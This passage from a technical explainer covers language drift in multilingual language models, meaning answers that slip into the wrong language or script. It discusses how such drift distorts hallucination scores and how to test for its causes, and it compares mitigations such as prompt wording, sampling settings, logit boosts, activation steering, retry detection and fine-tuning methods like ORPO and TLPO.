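| Mistral-7B | 0.6% | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 35.2% | 73.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B switched languages in more than half of its answers, while the other models hardly ever did. The sentence instead made most of them decline to answer more often.

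Random sampling can't explain the switches, because the models always took the most probable token. Llama's tokenizer can't explain them either, since the smaller Llama model uses the same one and rarely switched. Marwah and colleagues suggest that models that know several languages better are more vulnerable. One model is weak evidence for this, especially since Qwen2.5 officially supports more than 29 languages and never switched.

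The sentence was part of the user's message and addressed the model directly, so the model may also have taken it as a sign that the user speaks Hindi. English was clearly the best choice for the answer, but the prompt didn't name a language, so this is a weaker test than one with the instruction "Answer in English."

The study can't show whether the Hindi language or its script caused the switches. The researchers also tried a Spanish sentence, to test a change of language without a change of script. But they detected switches by looking for characters from another script, so they would have missed any answer in Spanish. Many of the Devanagari answers were just names, such as "Oregon" written in Devanagari, so it's hard to say whether the model changed its language or only its script.

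### How correct answers become hallucinations

The trivia test compares each answer with a list of accepted English answers. Anything that doesn't match and isn't an "I don't know" counts as a hallucination, which normally means a false statement that the model presents as fact. A correct answer of "Oregon" written in Devanagari doesn't match, so it counts as a hallucination.

By this measure, the Hindi sentence raised Llama-3.1-8B's hallucination rate from 41.6% to 71.0%. The researchers then read the answers that had switched script. Of these, 148 had been correct without the Hindi sentence, and 120 of those were still correct apart from the script. Removing the 120 from the 355 supposed hallucinations leaves 235, a rate of 47.0%.

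| Result for Llama-3.1-8B | Without the Hindi sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the accepted answers | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Correct but in Devanagari | – | 24.0% |
| "I don't know" | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Other errors | 41.6% | 47.0% |

The rate of real errors therefore rose by about 5 percentage points, not 29. A developer who saw only the original score might try to improve the model's knowledge or replace its source documents, when the main problem was the script.

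The 120 answers still belong in a category of their own, like the correct answers in the wrong language in the earlier scoring example.

Multiple-choice tests have the opposite weakness. On a second set of questions, the models only had to choose between A, B, C and D, and the researchers compared the probabilities of those four letters. The Hindi sentence did not significantly reduce Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on these questions. A test in that format can't detect drift, because the model never writes a sentence.

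### A removal test

To find out whether an image or document caused the language drift, a tester can rerun the prompt without it, then with a neutral replacement, and compare the answers. Removing it is the quickest check but isn't enough by itself. For example, the question "What can I cook with this?" makes no sense without the photo, and the model may reply in a different language only because it is asking for the photo.

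Documents have a similar problem, because even one in the right language can change an answer completely. When Marwah and colleagues put an English paragraph from Wikipedia before the trivia questions, the models declined to answer between 42% and nearly 100% of the time. A tester who compared a Hindi document with no document therefore couldn't separate the effect of its language from the effect of having a document at all.

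The tester should therefore keep the question and the instruction "Answer in Urdu" the same and prepare several versions of the rest.

| Version | For the photo of dates with Arabic writing | For an Arabic document |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The photo as the user sent it | The document as retrieved |
| One cue removed | The same photo with the writing blurred | The same document in Urdu |
| Neutral replacement | A photo of plain dates in a bowl | An Urdu document of the same length on another topic |
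| Foreign language only | A photo of an Arabic sign about parking | An Arabic document of the same length on another topic |
| No image or document | A description of the photo in English, the language of the request | The question alone |

The description should be in the language of the request because an Urdu description would give the model extra Urdu text. For a document, a person who reads both languages should check the translation, particularly names and quotations.

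To investigate a single drifted answer, the tester can run each version 50 times, as when resampling from the confusion point. To learn about a product in general, it's better to collect many photos or documents and run each version of each one once. The most useful comparison to choose in advance is between the original and the version with one cue removed, for the same reason as in the test of religious topics.

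Comparing the versions should narrow down the cause.

| Result for the photo | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Arabic only when Arabic writing is visible | The writing |
| Arabic with the original and the blurred photo, but not with plain dates | Something else in the photo, such as the packaging or the setting |
| English with every photo, but Urdu with the description | Having an image at all, as in the LLaVA models |
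| Arabic with every version, including the description | The question or the model itself |

The tester should count each destination language separately, because blurring the writing could turn Arabic answers into English ones without changing language fidelity.

Suppose a tester has 200 photos with Arabic writing and gets these invented results.

| | Arabic answer with blurred writing | Other answer with blurred writing |
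|---|---|---|
| Arabic answer with the original | 6 | 18 |
| Other answer with the original | 4 | 172 |

The original photos led to 24 Arabic answers (12%) and the blurred ones to 10 (5%). Because each photo appears in both versions, the tester can use McNemar's test, as Marwah and colleagues did for their questions. It looks only at the photos where the result changed. Here b is the number that gave Arabic only with the original, and c is the number that gave Arabic only with the blurred version:

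χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|18 − 4| − 1)² / (18 + 4) = 7.7

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With n photos, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 0.07 ± 0.045

The writing therefore added between 2.5 and 11.5 percentage points of drift into Arabic. The six photos that got an Arabic answer both with the writing visible and with it blurred need a closer look. The tester can next try those six cases with a photo of plain dates.

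## Keeping the answer in the requested language without retraining

A developer who can't retrain a model can still reduce drift in several ways. Rewording the prompt takes minutes and works with any model, and changing the sampling settings is almost as easy. Adjusting token scores or internal state requires much deeper access to the model. Checking each answer and regenerating it if it's in the wrong language also works with any model, but makes some users wait longer.

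### Naming the language

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page advises developers who use Claude to state the target language explicitly, preferably in the system prompt. Its example is "Always respond in French, regardless of the language the user writes in."

Naming the language in the prompt can remove most of the drift. When Ukarapol and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B in Arabic without naming a language, 98.3% of its news summaries were in the wrong language. When the prompt named Arabic, the figure fell to 5.6%. This worked less well in Korean, where the figure fell from 99.6% to 27.3%.

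An instruction can also have almost no effect, as when Kim and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to use the language of the user's latest message. Their system prompt gave a rule for choosing the language rather than naming one, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's advice. *GPT-5 ignores explicit language instructions*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives one anecdotal example of a similar failure. The system prompt told GPT-5 that it "MUST detect the language of the latest user message", but the model answered an English question about semester dates in German. The app had added German web pages to the prompt, and the developer suspects that they influenced the answer.

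An app should therefore work out the language in its own code where it can, then name it in the prompt. Anthropic recommends this for apps that let users pick a language.

Earlier answers in the wrong language may weaken even a direct instruction. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) test this kind of conflict by pairing a user's instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, with prewritten assistant messages that show a competing pattern. A developer can run a similar test by asking for Urdu in conversations that contain one, five or ten Arabic answers and checking when the model stops following the instruction. If it stops after only a few Arabic answers, the app should remove or translate answers in the wrong language before sending the conversation back to the model.

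The position of the instruction matters too. The table shows line pass rates, in percent, for the cross-lingual prompts of Marchisio and colleagues.

| Model | Separate instruction at the start | Separate instruction at the end | Within the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 86.7 | 85.1 | 69.0 |
| Command R+ | 94.4 | 95.2 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 91.7 |

A language instruction can be part of the request, as in "Write an essay in Korean", or a separate sentence, such as "Reply in Korean". The gap between positions is large only for Command R. Its overall average on the benchmark is 68.1%, which is lower than all three of its figures for instruction position, so those figures can't cover the whole benchmark and the positions may not have been compared on the same prompts. Still, adding a separate sentence takes almost no effort.

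Better prompt wording helps less when the model already answers in the right language, with only stray words from another. *Language Confusion Gate* tested a prompt that explained the problem and showed a faulty Korean sentence with its correction. The share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

### Adding examples

A prompt can also include a sample request with a good answer. One such example raised Command R's cross-lingual line pass rate from 68.1% to 82.9%. Marchisio and colleagues compared results by the position of the language instruction and found the biggest gain when it was within the request, where the model had done worst (from 69.0% to 80.6%).

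The same technique lowered the pass rate on monolingual requests from 98.6% to 68.3%. The examples were deliberately in languages other than the target, to show the model the task without giving away the language. This apparently led Command R to answer in the wrong language when the prompt didn't name one. A developer who uses such examples should add them only to cross-lingual requests.

Even examples in the target language can increase drift. In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, they did so for Russian questions, and more strongly for Chinese questions with English passages, where the share of answers in Chinese fell from 88.3% without examples to 68.4% with four. If longer reasoning causes this, examples that go straight to the answer might do less harm.

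### Changing how the software picks tokens

Lowering the temperature makes the model less likely to sample an improbable foreign word. Marchisio and colleagues measured the effect on Command R's monolingual word pass rate.

| Temperature | Average of six languages | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.5 | 74.5 | 74.7 |
| 0.7 | 94.2 | 91.8 | 90.3 |
| 0.3 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| 0 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 95.9 |

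Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 gives most of the benefit. A product that already runs at 0.3 would gain little from going lower, and lower temperatures make answers less varied. Reducing top-p from 0.75 to 0.1 raised the average only from 96.3% to 97.4%.

A low temperature can't fix drift when the wrong word is the most probable one. For Qwen3-8B, always choosing the most probable token reduced stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%, the same drop as with the explanatory prompt. Temperature also has little effect on lines in the wrong language, as the earlier results for Command R showed.

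Beam search is another way to pick tokens. The software keeps several partial answers, extends each one at every step, and retains those with the highest total probability. A foreign word that is probable at one step may later be dropped because the words after it are improbable.

| Command R | One partial answer | Ten partial answers |
|---|---|---|
| Word pass rate, monolingual | 97.8 | 99.0 |
| Word pass rate, cross-lingual | 94.9 | 96.7 |
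| Line pass rate, monolingual | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| Line pass rate, cross-lingual | 74.1 | 68.4 |

Beam search reduced stray words but made whole lines in the wrong language more common when the request was cross-lingual. That makes sense if the model assigns a higher overall probability to an English answer, because a wider search is then more likely to find it. Beam search also needs much more computation.

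Marchisio and colleagues conclude that beam search beats ordinary sampling on cross-lingual lines, with a best score of 74.1% against 68.2%. But the 74.1% comes from a beam search that keeps only one partial answer, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0. The sampling tests included temperature 0 and never exceeded 68.2%, so the gap must come from some other difference between the two sets of runs.

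### Changing the token scores

If the developer can access the model's token scores, software can favour the target language each time the model chooses a token. It first sorts the vocabulary by script, using Unicode ranges, and treats digits and punctuation as neutral. It can then change each token's score, z, in one of three ways before converting the scores into probabilities.

- Hard mask: z becomes −∞ for tokens in other scripts, so the model can't write them.
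- Soft penalty: z becomes 1.1 × z for tokens in the target script and 0.9 × z for tokens in other scripts.
- Boost: z becomes z + α for tokens in the target script and neutral tokens, where α is a positive number.

Suppose the model is writing the Ramadan meal plan in Urdu, and only three candidates remain for the next word. Their scores are 8.8 for *khajoor* ("dates" in Urdu), 8.4 for *tamr* (the same in Arabic) and 9.3 for the English word "dates". These scores correspond to probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%.

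With a boost of α = 2, the two words in Arabic letters each gain a factor of e², or 7.39:

- *khajoor*: 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.22
- *tamr*: 0.20 × 7.39 = 1.48
- "dates": 0.50

Dividing each number by their sum, 4.20, gives the new probabilities. The table compares the boost with the other two methods.

| Next word | Before | Hard mask | Soft penalty | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *khajoor* (Urdu) | 30% | 60% | 52% | 53% |
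| *tamr* (Arabic) | 20% | 40% | 34% | 35% |
| "dates" (English) | 50% | 0% | 14% | 12% |

All three methods make English much less likely. They also make Arabic more likely, because they can't tell it from Urdu.

*Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested a hard mask on Llama 3 8B. For Chinese questions with English passages, the model's written reasoning fell from an average of 104.0 tokens to 38.6, and the ROUGE score fell from 0.182 to 0.155. The paper argues that strict filtering cuts reasoning short and harms quality. Reasoning did get shorter in all three target languages, but in Arabic and Russian the ROUGE score stayed about the same or rose slightly.

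**Soft penalties.** The same paper proposes a gentler alternative, the soft penalty. The table shows how often the model answered in the target language when the passages were in English.

| Target language | Instruction only | Instruction and soft penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 68.4% | 90.6% |
| Arabic | 85.4% | 96.4% |
| Russian | 80.2% | 95.4% |

The Chinese ROUGE score rose from 0.182 to 0.306. Translating the drifted answers afterwards raised it only to 0.263, so the gain was not just from having more text in Chinese. Some of the improvement in language may matter less than it seems to, though, because most of the drift in this study came from English spellings of names.

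The penalty didn't reliably help with short answers. Among answers under 50 tokens, 58.2% were in Chinese with the penalty and 68.5% without it. This comparison is rough because the penalty also changed which answers were short. But the penalty isn't applied to the first few tokens, to avoid a clumsy opening, so it can't prevent an answer from starting in the wrong language.

Multiplying the scores also works as intended only if the leading candidates have positive scores, and the strength of the effect depends on how large those scores are. Subtracting 10 from every score in the meal-plan example gives −1.2, −1.6 and −0.7, which correspond to the same probabilities as before. But multiplying a negative number by 1.1 lowers it, and multiplying it by 0.9 raises it, so the penalty would increase the probability of the English word from 50% to 55%.

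**Boosts.** Adding a constant avoids this flaw. Ukarapol and colleagues show that a boost never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two boosted words, so *khajoor* and *tamr* stay at 3 to 2. It therefore shifts probability towards a script without affecting the model's choice of words within that script.

They also tested an adaptive version, which applies the boost only when the model is unsure which script to use:

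|a − b| < β

Here, a is the probability of the best token in the boosted set, b is the probability of the best token outside it, and β is a threshold between 0 and 1. In the example, the difference is 0.20, so a threshold of 0.5 would trigger the boost.

The table shows the percentage of Llama 3 8B's summaries that were in the wrong language. For comparison, it includes a version of the model with extra multilingual training.

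| Target language | Prompt names the language | Multilingual training | Boost | Adaptive boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chinese | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hindi | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Korean | 27.3 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 11.5 |
| French | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The boost worked at least as well as multilingual training in all five languages, and summary quality stayed about the same or improved slightly. The simple boost had no measurable effect on speed, but the adaptive version reduced it by about 27%, from 1,146 to 838 tokens per second.

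The boost can't have kept the French summaries in French, because English uses the same letters, so the low French figure must come from the prompt. Of the boosted Korean summaries, 10.4% still failed, but only 3.5% of the tokens were in the wrong script. That is too few for all the failures to be entirely in English, so many must be mixed texts or detector errors.

### Why script isn't enough

None of these methods would have prevented the Arabic answer in Lahore, because Urdu and Arabic share most of their letters. A boost could even make an Arabic answer more likely, if some of the probability it takes away from English goes to Arabic.

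Standard Urdu and Arabic text use different Unicode characters for some letters that look alike, including "k" and "y", so a finer filter that masks the Arabic versions might help. It would still let *tamr* through, because its letters have the same codes in both languages, but it would soon interrupt a longer Arabic passage. The model might then produce Arabic misspelled with Urdu characters, so a developer would have to test the filter before relying on it.

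Another option is to boost only words from an Urdu dictionary. In the example, boosting *khajoor* alone would raise its probability to 76% and lower *tamr*'s to 7%. But real tokens are often fragments that occur in both languages, and Urdu has borrowed many Arabic words, so you can't tell from a list of tokens which language a shared fragment belongs to.

Script-based constraints also damage text that should contain another script. If a user asks in Urdu for help with a Python program, a hard mask that allows only Arabic letters prevents the model from writing the code. It also blocks web addresses, English quotations and names such as "iPhone". Similarly, a mask that allows only Latin letters can prevent an English answer from quoting a verse of the Quran in Arabic.

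*Language Confusion Gate* tries to solve this with a small neural network that uses the model's internal state to predict which scripts are acceptable for the next token. The method sorts tokens into four groups: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, and everything else. If the model is about to choose a token from a group that the network rejects, the software masks that group for one step.

The network learns from the model's own predictions, after they are corrected for the long embeddings that unfairly favor some Chinese and Latin tokens. Training the network doesn't change the model. The table shows the network's effect on translations that should contain no Latin letters.

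| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese, before | After | Stray Latin letters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 0.4% | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Translation quality didn't suffer. The gate allowed 86.7% of the English words that human reviewers considered natural in Qwen3-8B's translations, so it would have blocked about one in seven. On texts where Latin letters can be appropriate, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations that contained any fell from 46.3% to 25.9%. That is about a third lower than the 38.4% in human translations, although the paper describes it as not much lower. Claude Sonnet 4's share was even lower, at 23.3%, so a low share isn't necessarily a fault.

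The gate can't help with Urdu and Arabic either, because both are in the "everything else" group, which the software never masks. Hindi and Russian are in that group too, so the gate wouldn't stop an Urdu answer from turning into Hindi, even though the two languages use different scripts.

The gate and the adaptive boost don't intervene when the model is very confident. This preserves code and names, but it also allows drift when the model is confident in the wrong language. If the model gives an English word a probability of 90% and the most likely Urdu word 5%, the difference of 0.85 exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the boost does nothing. The model's confidence isn't enough to distinguish an English word in a computer program, which should be kept, from the start of an English answer, which should be prevented.

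### Shifting the internal state

Changing the model's internal state doesn't depend on the script, so it could in principle separate Urdu from Arabic. The simplest version adds a fixed list of numbers, v, to the internal state, h, while the model writes:

new h = h + v

This is how Hinck and colleagues reduced English answers to questions about images, with a v calculated from a single sentence in two languages.

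*Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) finds v more systematically, at a point in the model where texts with the same meaning have similar internal states whatever their language. It uses linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that looks for directions along which groups are far apart compared with the spread within each group. Here the groups are languages. For a single direction, w, the method maximises:

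separation = (spread between languages along w) / (spread within languages along w)

A direction would score high if Urdu and Arabic texts differ along it whatever their topic, and low if it mainly reflects whether a text is about food. The method combines the results into one vector per language. Developers can calculate these vectors in advance, so the only extra work while the model is writing is one addition. The paper reports that this reduces language confusion.

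Other interventions are more selective. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* turns off 100 neurons that favour the wrong language, and Deng and colleagues subtract a feature associated with Chinese just before the model switches languages.

All these methods require access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. The developer also has to choose the layer and the strength of the push. If the push is too weak, it may raise an Urdu word's probability from 10% to 30% while an English word stays ahead at 40%, so at a temperature of 0 the answer won't change. If it's too strong, it can distort the meaning or force Urdu words into quotations or code.

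There is also little evidence on related languages, because Hinck and colleagues corrected drift into English. For Urdu and Arabic, a developer should calculate v from texts on many topics. If the Arabic examples are mostly religious and the Urdu ones mostly secular, steering the model away from Arabic could also steer it away from religious content, which a meal plan for Ramadan needs.

### Checking the answer and trying again

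An app can also run a language detector on each answer and ask the model for another answer if the language is wrong. This doesn't require access to the model's scores, and it can catch drift between languages that share a script, as long as the detector can tell them apart.

Suppose 5% of answers drift, the detector catches 90% of those, and it wrongly flags 2% of good answers. These figures are invented. The share of answers that it flags is:

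r = 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064

Some drifted answers get past the detector: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5% of the total. The app retries the flagged 6.4%, and if it sends the second answer without checking it, 5% of those will have drifted too. The remaining drift is:

0.005 + 0.064 × 0.05 = 0.0082

One retry therefore reduces drift from 5% to 0.82%, and the model writes only 6.4% more answers. With drift rate d, detection rate s and up to n retries, the general formula is:

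remaining drift = d(1 − s)(1 + r + … + rⁿ⁻¹) + rⁿd

This assumes that every attempt has the same independent 5% chance of drifting. But a photo, document or topic in the prompt may cause the same error each time. Suppose one prompt in 20 contains a cue that makes the model drift 90% of the time, while other prompts rarely cause drift. The overall rate is still about 5%, but retries help far less.

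| Maximum retries | Remaining drift if every prompt has the same risk | Remaining drift if one prompt in 20 has a strong cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.82% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 0.55% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 0.54% | 3.6% |
| No limit | 0.53% | 2.4% |

In the middle column, retrying more than twice barely helps, because nearly all the remaining drift is in answers the detector missed. Only a better detector would reduce it further. In the last column, prompts with a strong cue keep producing answers in the wrong language until the model gets one right or the detector misses a wrong one. If the cue caused drift every time, the rate would stay at 5% however often the app retried. Retrying doesn't help at a temperature of 0 either, because the model usually repeats its answer.

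A retry should therefore change the model's input. In the German example from OpenAI's forum, resending the same question with the same German web pages would probably produce another German answer. The app could ask for English in the new prompt, translate the pages or leave them out. It should also leave out the rejected answer, which would be another cue to answer in German.

If a good Urdu answer needs a long Quranic verse, the detector may wrongly flag the answer as Arabic each time the app regenerates it. The app therefore needs a limit on retries and should exclude quotations before checking the language.

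An app can save time by checking the first few sentences of an answer and restarting it if they are in the wrong language, before the user sees anything. When Oh and colleagues gave models English questions with Korean phrases, most of the answers in the wrong language were wrong from the start, and the models almost never switched back. The app still needs to check the full answer in case the language changes later, and detectors are less reliable on short texts.

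If the retries fail, the app can translate the last answer into the target language. In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, translated answers generally scored lower than answers written with the soft penalty. But the user in Lahore can't understand the Arabic meal plan, so even a slightly clumsy Urdu translation would be much more useful to them.

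## Training a model to keep to the requested language

Developers who can retrain a model can try to prevent drift, so that fewer answers need checking or regenerating. The place to start is the training data, because a model trained on answers in the wrong language will learn to do the same. This probably happened with the malformed pairs behind the Claude Opus 4.6 case.

### Auditing the data

Many good training pairs have a prompt in one language and an answer in another, so an audit can't just delete every mismatch. It has to compare the answer with the target language:

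1. Work out the target language of each pair from the prompt alone, using the same ranking as for a drift test.
2. Identify the language of the answer with the same steps as in a drift test.
3. For each source of data, make a table of target languages and answer languages. A faulty translation script usually affects a whole batch. If 4% of the English prompts in one source have Arabic answers and almost none do elsewhere, something probably went wrong in that source.
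4. Look for pairs where someone translated only the prompt. If a dataset has an English and an Urdu version of the same pair, the two answers should be in different languages. If they are identical, the translation skipped one of them. Where only one version survives, have someone who reads both languages check a sample from each suspicious batch.
5. Translate the answer or generate a new one, and check the result. If neither works, delete the pair.

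Either an English prompt and answer may have become an Urdu prompt with an English answer, or an Arabic prompt and answer may have become an English prompt with an Arabic answer.

| Prompt | Answer | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| English, asks for an Urdu answer | Urdu | Keep |
| Urdu, asks for a translation into Arabic | Arabic | Keep |
| Urdu, asks what an English email means | Urdu | Keep |
| Urdu, asks for a Python program | Code with Urdu comments | Keep |
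| English with some Urdu phrases | English with the same phrases | Keep |
| English, names no language | Arabic | Repair or delete |
| English, asks for an Urdu answer | Arabic | Repair, or use as a bad example |

Simple filters make mistakes with such pairs. To remove translation requests, *TLPO* dropped every training prompt containing characters from outside the target language, which excluded between 1.7% (Arabic) and 6.5% (Korean) of the prompts. This rule deletes a good Korean question that quotes an English email, but keeps a prompt written entirely in Korean that asks for an English poem.

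In *Think Natively* (2025), Zhang, Liang and colleagues avoided half-translated pairs by translating only the questions. They translated English maths questions into five languages and had a DeepSeek model write new answers in the language of each question. They kept only the answers that were correct and entirely in that language. About 20,000 of 37,500 passed, so newly generated answers can't be assumed to meet both conditions.

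### Multilingual fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a reference answer, token by token:

loss = − Σ log P(reference token | prompt, earlier tokens)

Raising the probability of the next Urdu word lowers the total probability of all other words, since probabilities add up to 1. But the loss does not distinguish an Arabic word from an Urdu word that isn't in the reference.

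In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues compared English and multilingual training, starting from Command R before any instruction tuning. They fine-tuned the model, then applied preference tuning, which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer. The table shows pass rates in percent.

| Version | Lines, monolingual | Words, monolingual | Lines, cross-lingual | Words, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
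| Untuned, with a question-and-answer template | 85.3 | 99.7 | 20.9 | 97.0 |
| Untuned, with five examples in the prompt | 99.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| English fine-tuning | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 | 91.7 |
| English fine-tuning and preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 | 90.0 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning and preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 | 86.9 |

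Only 10% of the multilingual fine-tuning data was in languages other than English, but that was enough to fix nearly all the monolingual lines. Pikabea and colleagues later found something similar when they mixed multilingual text into visual training.

For cross-lingual requests, multilingual fine-tuning was no better than English fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that these requests mainly require the model to follow an English instruction such as "Reply in French". If so, the most useful training pairs would be English requests with answers in other languages, and a careless audit deletes those pairs.

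Preference tuning kept more lines in the requested language when the prompt was in a different one, but it made stray words from other languages more common in every case. None of the tuned versions did as well as the untuned model with five examples in its prompt, so tuning also has to avoid damaging an ability the model already has.

### Wrong-language answers as bad examples

Preference methods can tell a model directly that an answer is in the wrong language. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* uses ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which adds a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

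loss = fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer + 0.1 × ln(1 + odds of rejected answer / odds of chosen answer)

The odds of an answer are P / (1 − P), where P is the average probability per token. Suppose P is 0.5 for an Urdu answer and 0.4 for the same answer in Arabic. The odds are 1 and 0.67, so the penalty before weighting is ln(1.67), or 0.51. If training lowers the Arabic answer's P to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.11.

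The experiment used about 10,000 Korean prompts, each with a Korean answer to prefer and an English answer to reject. The Korean answers were translations of the English ones, so the two differed mainly in language. The researchers trained two small models, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo2-7B. Besides ORPO, they tried plain fine-tuning and DPO, which widens the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers without ORPO's fine-tuning term. The table shows the percentage of OLMo2's answers in which more than 90% of the sentences were in Korean.

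| Temperature | Original | Fine-tuning | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.2 | 99.7 | 92.7 | 99.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.0 | 99.8 | 89.4 | 99.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 96.8 | 52.1 | 96.8 |

ORPO worked very well, but fine-tuning on the Korean answers alone worked just as well. These results therefore don't support the paper's claim that ORPO succeeded because it penalises unwanted languages. The model did assign mixed-language text a lower probability after ORPO than after the other methods, but this had no visible effect on what it wrote.

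Neither method significantly lowered scores on a Korean multiple-choice test. That is limited reassurance, because the model doesn't write anything in such a test.

### Correcting only the wrong token

If one Arabic word spoils a 300-word Urdu answer, rejecting the whole answer also penalises 299 good words. *TLPO*, published by researchers at Samsung SDS in April 2026, trains the model only at the confusion point:

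1. The model answers a training prompt. If the answer contains no wrong-language text, training skips it.
2. A program finds the first wrong-language token and lists the 16 most probable tokens at that position.
3. The model continues from each candidate for three more tokens, and the program checks whether the result is in the wrong language.
4. Training lowers the probability of the bad candidates and raises that of the good ones.

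The size of each change depends on the candidate's "advantage":

A = p × (R − μ) / Z

Here p is the candidate's probability, R is its reward, and μ is the average reward weighted by probability. Z scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to 1.

Take the earlier example with four candidates after *iftar mein*: *khajoor* (30%), *pani* (24%), *phal* (12%) and the Arabic *tamr* (16%). If the Urdu words get a reward of 1 and *tamr* gets 0, then μ is 0.66 / 0.82, or 0.80. The advantages are:

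- *khajoor*: +0.23
- *pani*: +0.18
- *phal*: +0.09
- *tamr*: −0.50

The Urdu words share the gain in proportion to their original probabilities, so the model should keep its preference for *khajoor* over *phal*. Training then maximises this objective, averaged over the candidates:

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

The ratio r is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip stops a single update from changing the probability too much. The last term penalises the model for moving away from its original version, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

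In a test with eight candidate tokens, three of them in the wrong language, training also made wrong-language tokens outside the list less likely. For Llama 3.1 8B in Korean, training with four candidates lowered task accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while training with 16 lowered it by less than one point.

### How TLPO compares with the other methods

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Each run took about 6 to 10 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The next table shows the share of answers without wrong-language words under each of the paper's two rules for English, and the average accuracy on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

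| Method | Clean answers, English ignored | Accuracy | Clean answers, English counted as an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 96.68 | 58.35 | 63.27 | 58.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.14 | 50.71 | 47.20 | 50.71 |
| DPO | 98.31 | 55.94 | 72.73 | 54.60 |
| ORPO | 97.27 | 55.12 | 69.75 | 54.61 |
| TLPO | 99.19 | 58.08 | 77.59 | 56.17 |

When English is ignored, TLPO matches fine-tuning on fidelity, and its main advantage is that it hardly lowers accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, which used reference answers from an existing dataset, while the other three methods learned from the model's own answers. For example, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on English maths problems from 78.48% to 59.35%, but this drop could be due to poor reference answers as much as to the method. Fine-tuning each model on its own clean answers would be a better test.

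Some individual results were also weaker than the averages. DPO and TLPO gave Llama the same accuracy (55.95%) and nearly the same share of clean answers (99.18% and 99.44%). In Arabic, TLPO lowered Llama's accuracy from 56.10% to 53.53%, while DPO lowered it only to 55.77%. The largest loss was on English maths problems that required an Arabic solution, where accuracy fell from 74.86% to 65.18%.

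### What ignoring English hides

The rule treats English as neutral because abbreviations, technical terms and headings are often in English, and penalizing them could damage the model's knowledge. This is reasonable for single words, but the rule also accepts an answer written entirely in English.

Fine-tuning looks like a success or a failure depending on whether English counts as drift. Under the neutral rule, which doesn't count it, 99.14% of the fine-tuned models' answers are clean. When English counts, only 47.20% are, which is worse than before training. The accuracy figures are identical under both rules on every test, so these appear to be the same models scored twice. A developer who used only the neutral rule would believe the problem was solved and release a model that writes English in more of its answers than before.

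Technical terms don't account for all of this English. When the original models answered exam questions written in the target language, about 42% of their words counted as errors under the strict rule, compared with 0.11% under the neutral one. TLPO training with the strict rule reduced the 42% only to about 40%. The method may have little effect on answers that are in English from the start, because if all 16 candidates are English, they get the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from.

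A developer should therefore accept only particular English terms. One option is to ignore isolated words on an approved list and count every full English sentence as drift.

### Rewarding the language of the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and the two parts can be in different languages. The user in Lahore needs the meal plan in Urdu, but the model's reasoning should be in Urdu only if someone will read it.

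*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose early version mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The developers added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

reward = target-language words in the reasoning / all words in the reasoning

They added this number to the rewards for correctness and other qualities. In a test on a smaller model, language consistency gradually got worse without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, the model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding.

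The reward doesn't cover the final answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, warn that the finished model may reason and respond in English when asked a question in a language other than English or Chinese.

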